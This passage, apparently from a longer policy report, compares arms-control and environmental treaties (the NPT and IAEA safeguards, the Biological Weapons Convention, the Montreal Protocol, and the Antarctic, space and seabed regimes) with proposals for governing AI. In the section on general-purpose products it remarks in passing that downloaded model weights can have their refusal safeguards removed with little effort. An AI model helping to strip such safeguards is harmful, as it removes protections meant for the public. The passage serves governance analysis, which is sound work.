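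The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It is also fairly easy to leave, since a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

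The IAEA's main method resembles bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check whether the amounts add up. If a plant starts a period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find 89 kg, somebody has to explain the missing kilogram. Inspectors also test samples, seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to trust the operator's figures.

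Measurements are never exact, so the IAEA needs to decide how much missing material matters. It uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming the state had already built and tested the necessary facilities.

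| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Metal made of uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
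| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These figures determine how often inspectors visit, since the aim is to detect a missing significant quantity before a state could turn it into a bomb. Bookkeeping works less well at very large plants. At a plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals to help detect losses that the bookkeeping misses.

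The thresholds are also partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and its members already underfund it. A state might therefore be able to divert enough plutonium for a bomb without crossing the IAEA's threshold.

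### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them Russian or American. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did far more to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons than the number of weapons.

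It is hard to know how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains why nine countries have nuclear weapons rather than the twenty Kennedy forecast. He was campaigning for a ban on nuclear tests, so his numbers were a warning as well as a forecast. American protection left allies such as West Germany and Japan with less need for their own bombs, and in the 1970s American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty and its inspectors probably helped most by reassuring governments that their neighbours were not building bombs, which removed a reason to start, even for countries that could afford to.

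The failures happened in different ways:

- India never joined the treaty. In 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.
- Pakistan never joined either. The engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a contractor in the Netherlands in the 1970s, took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.
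- Israel also stayed out. It built its programme around a reactor from France, probably had a bomb by 1967, and has never officially confirmed that it has any.
- North Korea joined in 1985. By 1992 inspectors' samples showed that its account of its plutonium was false. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Peaceful assistance made some nuclear weapons programmes possible. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received such help and later built weapons, and adds that the treaty legitimised their programmes. It legitimised only France's, because India and Pakistan had not tested a device by the 1967 cut-off. But India lost little in the end by staying out of the treaty, because the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to sell it civilian technology. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*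 reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept IAEA safeguards only on particular materials and facilities.

North Korea is the more worrying case for anyone who trusts verification, because inspectors caught it cheating fourteen years before its first nuclear test and other governments still could not stop it. Threats, negotiations and a 1994 deal to freeze its reactors delayed the programme without ending it.

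Two countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined the treaty in 1991. Its president disclosed the bombs only in 1993, and the IAEA had to reconstruct the programme's history from production records. Libya joined the treaty in 1975 but secretly bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network. It gave up the programme in 2003, after American and British officials intercepted a shipment of the parts. Intelligence agencies had found the programme, which the IAEA's regular inspections had missed.

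Libya's later history may have discouraged other states from making similar deals. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the deal, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

### Iran and the limits of inspection

Iran shows how quickly verification can fail. Before June 2025, inspectors visited its nuclear facilities almost daily and calculated that it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough to make a bomb. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran shut the inspectors out of them. In November 2026, the IAEA could not say where the uranium was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

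A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in twenty years. Inspectors got into the Bushehr power station that month but not into the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while American attacks threaten it. The bombing may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also ended the best source of information about the uranium Iran had already enriched.

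The dispute has also disrupted the treaty's review conferences, which its members hold every five years or so. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and much of its daily work continues. In a recent year inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

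### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans all its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, with no exception for a privileged group of states. Members had nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

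The convention defines the forbidden items by their purpose. Members may not have microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful work doesn't justify, nor equipment for delivering them as weapons. The same anthrax culture can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. This wording has lasted well because it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. But compliance is very difficult to check because an inspector has to work out what somebody intends, which is the reason the American consultants gave in 1946.

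The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate partly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States and Britain accepted a treaty without inspections because they didn't expect to lose much. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Inspection is also less useful for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A nuclear inspector can look for missing kilograms of material, but a weapons scientist can remove a few drops of a culture, grow as much as necessary and destroy the evidence within hours. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

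The Soviet Union cheated almost from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer and ran much of the largest biological weapons programme in history. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed infected meat. Western intelligence agencies were suspicious but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

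Diplomats then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added verification. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would have sent teams to some of them, and members could have demanded an investigation when they suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater but might expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. The negotiations collapsed, and since then the convention has had only a support office with a handful of staff.

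The American objection was at least half right. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq had far more power than the protocol would have given anyone, and Iraq still hid its biological weapons programme from them for four years. But the inspectors did find an important clue when they added up Iraq's imports of the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. These came to nearly 40 tonnes, much more than its hospitals could use. Inspections under the protocol might therefore have deterred some cheating even if they couldn't have given proof. The United States compared the protocol with reliable verification, but the actual alternative was no verification.

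### Why these weapons have seen so little use

There have been more biological attacks than nuclear ones, but not nearly as many more as we would expect if chokepoints and inspectors were the main reason for restraint. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there is no well-documented case of large-scale biological warfare since Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War. A cult in Oregon infected about 750 people with salmonella in 1984, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001.

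Fear of retaliation explains a lot of nuclear restraint. It explains less about biological weapons, since an attacker might hope to pass off an outbreak as natural. But most armies have never much wanted biological weapons, because they take days to work, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. A long-standing sense that poison and disease are illegitimate ways to fight probably helps too. The convention may have strengthened that sense and made governments hide what they might otherwise have displayed, but neither the sense of illegitimacy nor the convention stopped the Soviet Union from making biological weapons in enormous quantities.

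The main barrier for terrorists seems to have been skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop but harmed nobody, apparently because it had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The FBI concluded that the American anthrax letters came from a scientist who had worked on anthrax for years at an army laboratory.

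The difficulty of making biological weapons is a fragile protection if a novice can learn from an AI model what an experienced microbiologist knows. A good safety record under the Biological Weapons Convention is therefore weak evidence that the treaty would still work once many more people had the necessary skills.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Nuclear history gets much more attention in discussions of AI than the history of biological weapons does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic safety rules are the most optimistic, probably because a national regulator for nuclear power stations doesn't need a rival country's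 permission.

Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project and doubted that AI developers could keep their key ideas secret for long, even with security comparable to that project's. He therefore argued against leaving safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Another study in the review attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to its unfairness and warns against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. It also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

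Critics object that AI is mostly software, has uses throughout the economy, comes from private companies and changes very fast. They also point out that there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. They raise these objections especially often against proposals for an AI equivalent of an atomic energy agency. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, since governments discussed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946.

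This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but a weak defence of the analogy, because almost nothing could count against the analogy if a failed comparison is also treated as a useful lesson. Hatz also selected works that explicitly draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison worthless are less likely to appear in the sample. It would be better to ask which features made nuclear containment work and whether AI has them.

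### Material against software

The IAEA's accounting works because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left, so the inventory no longer matches the records. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Weights are more like microbes than uranium, because one copy of a model or a small sample of a microbe can supply any number of users. Weights are probably even harder to control than microbes, since a copied file doesn't die in transit and works as well as the original on suitable hardware.

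One work in Hatz's review argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrated on hardware, which would make chips the counterpart of uranium. But other researchers in the review, who favour controls on chips, admit that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of finished weights has no nuclear parallel. A state that obtains a bomb design must still spend years making the explosive, whereas anyone who obtains weights already has the finished product.

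The nuclear regime had trouble controlling information. Khan's stolen designs did more to spread nuclear weapons than any stolen plutonium, and no inspector could have counted them. But his customers still needed thousands of precisely made parts, which intelligence agencies could intercept.

### A fixed threshold against a falling cost

The IAEA still uses the uranium thresholds from its first safeguards glossary, published in 1980. They can stay fixed because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. Better bomb designs need somewhat less material, which is one reason for the argument over 4 kg and 8 kg, but nobody expects a design that needs only a few grams.

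No such minimum is known for AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want an international system that could halt any training run above a set amount of compute. They acknowledge that their limit, like the threshold in Amodei's proposal, would soon go out of date. Toner compares AI to a bomb that needs less material every year. If the plutonium needed fell by two-thirds each year, the slowest rate considered earlier for the cost of AI, the IAEA's 8 kg threshold would have to drop to 2.7 kg after one year and 33 grams after five. By Moore's rule that halving the threshold doubles the inspections, inspectors would then need to visit 243 times as often, raising the IAEA's 14,000 days in the field to about 3.4 million.

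Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could lower the limit regularly, for example whenever a new model matched an older one with less compute. That would keep the rule accurate, but it would reopen a difficult political argument every year or so, and the IAEA's members have avoided halving one number for decades.

Nuclear technology got cheaper too, so the contrast isn't absolute. In 1946 the American enrichment plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but Barnard and colleagues warned that no law of nature required them to be that way. Centrifuges later proved them right by making enrichment cheap enough for Pakistan and small enough to hide. Containment survived because this change happened once, over decades, and the bomb still needed uranium.

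### A weapon against a general-purpose product

Very few people have a legitimate use for highly enriched uranium, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could let countries keep nuclear power in exchange for giving up the bomb. Most lost little that their citizens would notice. A frontier AI model has no comparable dividing line between its peaceful uses and its use as a weapon.

The consultants of 1946 hoped that denatured fuel would provide such a line, but Baruch told the UN that the public had already overestimated denaturing. Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are a rough equivalent. Reversing denaturing takes a large chemical plant, while someone with a downloaded model can remove its safeguards with far less effort.

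The biological convention suits a general-purpose technology better than the nuclear treaty does, because it bans only hostile purposes and leaves useful work alone. A similar rule for AI would be easy to write and would inconvenience almost no one, but it would be nearly impossible to verify, as the Soviet programme showed for biological weapons. A nuclear-style rule about physical objects is easier to check, but for AI it would restrict many harmless users along with the dangerous ones. No wording avoids this trade-off entirely, although a rule limited to a few very large training runs would affect far fewer people than one that covered every copy of a model.

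Private ownership makes AI harder to bargain over than early nuclear weapons, but easier to regulate within a country. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes and could bargain with them, while AI companies have customers and investors who would resist a similar bargain. But a company has no army and no veto at the United Nations, so its own government can regulate it, whereas nobody could regulate Stalin. That regulation works only within one country's borders, and the companies' home governments are now rivals.

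The lack of consensus about AI's danger may also matter less than critics suggest. In 1946 almost everyone understood what an atomic bomb could do, yet Stalin's programme was already under way when Baruch gave his speech, only ten months after Hiroshima.

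## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest case to a worldwide decision to give up a useful technology. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that private companies sold to almost everyone in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam insulation, whereas the main customers for nuclear and biological weapons are governments. Every state has ratified the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

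Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks down CFCs, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then gives up that atom and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. The damage is worst over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, a ring of winds there traps very cold air, in which clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles help the chlorine destroy ozone each spring. Chemists predicted ozone loss from CFCs in 1974, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

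### How the protocol works

The original treaty required richer countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by about the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Members later added substances and brought the dates forward. The main deadlines are now as follows, with small exemptions for uses such as servicing old equipment.

| Substance | Typical use | Deadline for richer countries | Deadline for developing countries |
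|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Refrigerators, foam, spray cans | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Temporary replacements for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

A two-thirds vote of members, including majorities of both richer and developing countries, can tighten the schedule for a substance that the treaty already covers. The new dates bind all members, including those that voted against them. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which replacements are ready. A compute limit that experts lowered as training methods improved would need a similar procedure.

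Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has also paid developing countries' extra costs of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Richer members pay into it, and the two groups have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The total was well below the record $965 million for the previous three years and the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, thought necessary, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

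Finally, the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. Members may not trade the controlled substances with them or import refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. The negotiators also considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members later dropped the idea because customs officers would have had no good way to tell which boards had been cleaned this way.

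### Why states joined

The decision was easy for the United States. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, would come to about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if none did. Estimates that run so far into the future are rough, but even if the benefits of acting alone had been overstated by a factor of fifty, they would still have exceeded the cost.

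Production was also concentrated. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical companies made most of the rest. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but it was well placed to make the replacements, which would sell for more. Once American limits looked likely, it preferred worldwide rules that would bind its foreign competitors too. Governments therefore had only a few companies to regulate, in an industry with a reason to cooperate.

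Many of the substitutes often credited for the treaty's success were not ready in 1987. Electronics companies, for instance, thought they needed CFC solvents to clean circuit boards, then found that they could use water or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The deadlines prompted some of the inventions that made compliance affordable. This worked because chemists already had plausible candidates for substitutes and the first required cuts were small.

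### How trade limits change the payoff

Most countries had less to gain from acting alone than the United States did. Barrett analysed the trade limits as a way to change these countries' incentives. Invented numbers make his reasoning easier to follow.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5 units and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten give them up, each gains 10 and pays 5. But each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others gave up CFCs. Now suppose every member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1 unit.

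| Other countries that have joined | Trade limits | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 2 | −2 | Stay out |
| 8 | No | 8 | 4 | Stay out |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | −2 | Stay out |
| 8 | Yes | 0 | 4 | Join |

Without trade limits, staying out is always better by 4 units. With them, joining becomes better once more than four other countries have joined. In general, a country does better by joining when

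$$m \times t > c - b$$

where m is the number of other members, t is the trade loss that each of them imposes on an outsider, c is the cost of complying and b is the benefit to the country of its own compliance.

Trade limits therefore do little for a treaty with few members, so the negotiators delayed the treaty's start until at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A threat to stop trading must also be believable, since members would lose some trade too if they carried it out (which the table leaves out). Barrett thought this threat was believable because members that had restricted CFCs at home did not want production to move to countries that hadn't.

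The effect of the trade limits is hard to judge. Members rarely used them, which could mean that the threat worked or that countries joined for other reasons. China and India stayed out of the 1987 treaty despite its trade limits, and joined only after the members created the fund. In the formula, the fund lowers c. If it pays the full 5 units, a country gains by joining even when no other country has. The two measures probably worked best together, because paying countries to join is expensive if they can hold out for more, and punishing poor countries for staying out looks unfair if they can't afford to comply.

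### A slow recovery

Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year. Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades in the air and, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), are still leaking from old insulation and landfills.

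The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, and in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. Because scientists also measure ozone-depleting chemicals, NASA's Paul Newman could estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000.

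The treaty's exemption for feedstocks, ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, has turned out badly. The drafters exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that assumption. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the resulting emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Without the delay, recovery would come around 2066, later than the 2022 assessment's 2040, presumably because the study measures recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

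### Tracing the missing CFC-11

The treaty's most serious known case of cheating involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Members had reported almost no production since 2006, so the decline in its atmospheric concentration should have kept speeding up. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes the long-term monitoring that discoveries like this depend on.

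Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper. A second group of scientists used monitoring stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island. When the air at a station contained a lot of CFC-11, they used weather models to work out where that air had come from. In 2019 they attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year of the extra emissions to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

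The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Inspectors also caught cheating in North Korea, but the outcome there was worse. China had much less reason to resist than North Korea, because cheap foam was worth little to the state and the cheats were private firms breaking Chinese law.

But the source of the remaining extra emissions is still uncertain, since much of the world is out of range of any suitable station. In November 2026 members discussed building more stations in the regions with the fewest, but failed to agree on how to run them. Similarly, the air still contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants, than countries' reports can explain. Members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

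### Containment of a chemical, steering of an industry

The protocol contained CFCs by cutting off access to them, and it went further than the nuclear treaty because it left no privileged group of owners. But it didn't restrict refrigeration, which kept spreading. If refrigeration is the capability that matters, governments steered it by changing the chemicals and paying factories to convert. The ban made this steering effective, because manufacturers would have had little reason to buy a more expensive gas while competitors could still use the old one.

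Steering manufacturers away from CFCs created a new problem. Many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cut HFC use by about 80% by 2047. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The protocol's members could correct their mistake because they already had the schedules, the fund and the panels of experts.

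### What would correspond in AI

Refrigerator buyers want cold food and don't care which gas provides it. Chemists could therefore replace CFCs, even though the stability that made these gases safe to handle also let them reach the stratosphere. HCFCs are similar molecules that contain hydrogen, so most of them break down before they get that high. Some dangers from AI might have a similar remedy. Very few customers want help growing smallpox, so a model trained without that knowledge would suit nearly everyone else. But if the danger comes from general ability, as people who fear AI takeover believe, there is no obvious substitute, because customers are paying for general ability.

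Like CFCs, AI has a small group of producers, since few companies can train frontier models and even fewer make the chips. But a CFC plant has to keep running to supply its customers, whereas a developer that publishes its weights has supplied everyone permanently. DuPont could also expect to earn money from CFC replacements. A frontier developer might gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals, but a halt to frontier development would take away its next product and leave it without a replacement to sell.

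Members of an AI treaty could deny outsiders chips or access to models, and some draft treaties contain trade penalties. Whether these penalties would be enough depends on c and b. If compliance cost 20 units instead of 5, penalties of 1 unit from each of nine members would not make joining worthwhile. The cost of giving up CFCs fell as substitutes improved, whereas the cost of giving up AI rises as models become more useful. Even so, a government that shared Grace's fear that a system might destroy whoever built it would judge b to be greater than c and stop without any penalty, much as the United States had reason to act alone on CFCs. Officials in 1988 could estimate both numbers for CFCs, but there is no comparable agreement on how to estimate b for AI.

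CFC-11 from a hidden factory mixes into the whole atmosphere, so scientists in Hawaii can detect it without anyone's permission, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales can reveal a large data centre, but not what its owner is computing, and they would miss someone running a downloaded model on a few chips. Even with atmospheric monitoring, the first published evidence of the extra CFC-11 emissions came more than five years after they began. If the cost of matching an AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 240 in that time.

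## The treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed

Governments restricted CFCs after their production had become a large industry, but they agreed on most of the rules for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed before anyone could make much money there. Those rules have mostly held, although for decades hardly anyone had a reason to break them. The seabed rules now face a harder test, because the United States is considering permits for mining that an international authority claims the sole right to control.

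### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries and three others signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), in the United Nations' treaty series, which set aside the question of ownership. Under Article IV, no country gives up a claim by joining, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its position. In law, at least, a new Argentine base adds nothing to Argentina's claim, so Argentina has less reason to hurry to build one.

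The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Its inspection rights are much stronger than those in the nuclear and biological treaties. Any country with a vote can send its own observers to any station at any time, without an invitation or an international agency. They can examine all the equipment, board ships that are unloading and fly over any area. Governments could accept this because they had few secrets and little of military value to protect in Antarctica.

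A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty after the twelve original signatories gets a vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Decisions need the approval of every country with a vote.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, its members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, and France soon sided with Australia. Two years later the members adopted a protocol that bans all mineral activity except research, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* recounts. Antarctica had no mines to close. The ice is kilometres thick in places, and the same minerals are cheaper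 to mine elsewhere.

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. That is only the year when any country with a vote can first call a conference to review it. The conference could adopt a change with the support of a majority, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. But the change would take effect only if all 26 ratified it, so any of them could block it. Rules for controlling mining would also have to be in force before the ban could be lifted. The protocol's weak point is that any member can leave if an amendment adopted at such a conference has not taken effect within three years.

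Fishing has been harder to restrain. Hunters had killed most of the region's fur seals and large whales for profit before the 1959 treaty, which leaves countries' rights on the surrounding high seas untouched. A separate convention now limits the catch of krill, a small crustacean that whales and penguins eat. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new protected areas under that convention, and in 2025 krill boats reached the overall catch limit for the first time.

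### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from acquiring the Moon or any other part of space by claiming, using or occupying it. Members may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, or build military bases on the Moon. They may put conventional weapons into orbit, and nuclear missiles may pass through space on the way to their targets.

Each government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and pay for damage they cause. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million towards the clean-up. A similar rule for AI would make a government answerable to other countries for what developers in its territory do. However, a satellite has a launching state and a registration number, while it may be impossible to find out whose model an attacker used.

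Nobody has a right to inspect a satellite before or after launch. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit held mainly because such weapons would cost more than missiles on land, be hard to maintain and pass over a given target only at certain times. The Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, but the test missiles carried no warhead and did not complete a full circuit, so the US government did not treat the tests as a violation.

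Satellites are now valuable enough to be targets. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy them. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

The treaty barely addresses debris. In a 2007 test, China destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, which endanger everyone's spacecraft. The UN guidelines on limiting debris are voluntary. Countries and companies that launch satellites have the same incentives as Hardin's polluter, and these get worse as companies launch thousands of satellites.

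Countries also disagree about whether the ban on appropriation covers ore that a company digs up. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract, on roughly the reasoning that a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. A 1979 agreement declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

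### The deep seabed

Common heritage goes further than a ban on territorial claims. No state may claim the high seas, but anyone may fish there and keep the catch. If a resource is common heritage, nobody may take any of it without permission from a body that acts for all humankind, and everyone is entitled to a share of the benefits. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed this status for the deep seabed in 1967, when engineers expected companies to begin mining it soon for nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt.

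The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea in 1982. Under its *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, no state or company may appropriate them, and members must promote the transfer of mining technology to developing countries. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to issue contracts and share the proceeds. A company that wanted a contract had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the company didn't know which site it would get, it couldn't plan to hand over the worse one.

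President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of its mining rules, and most other industrial countries delayed ratifying it. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) describes the American objections and the changes governments made to meet them.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to transfer it to the Enterprise and developing countries | No compulsory transfer |
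| Output | A ceiling on production | No ceiling |
| Access to sites | The Authority could choose among qualified applicants | First come, first served |
| Power in the 36-member council | No guaranteed seat for the United States | A guaranteed American seat, and any three states in a four-member group can block most decisions |

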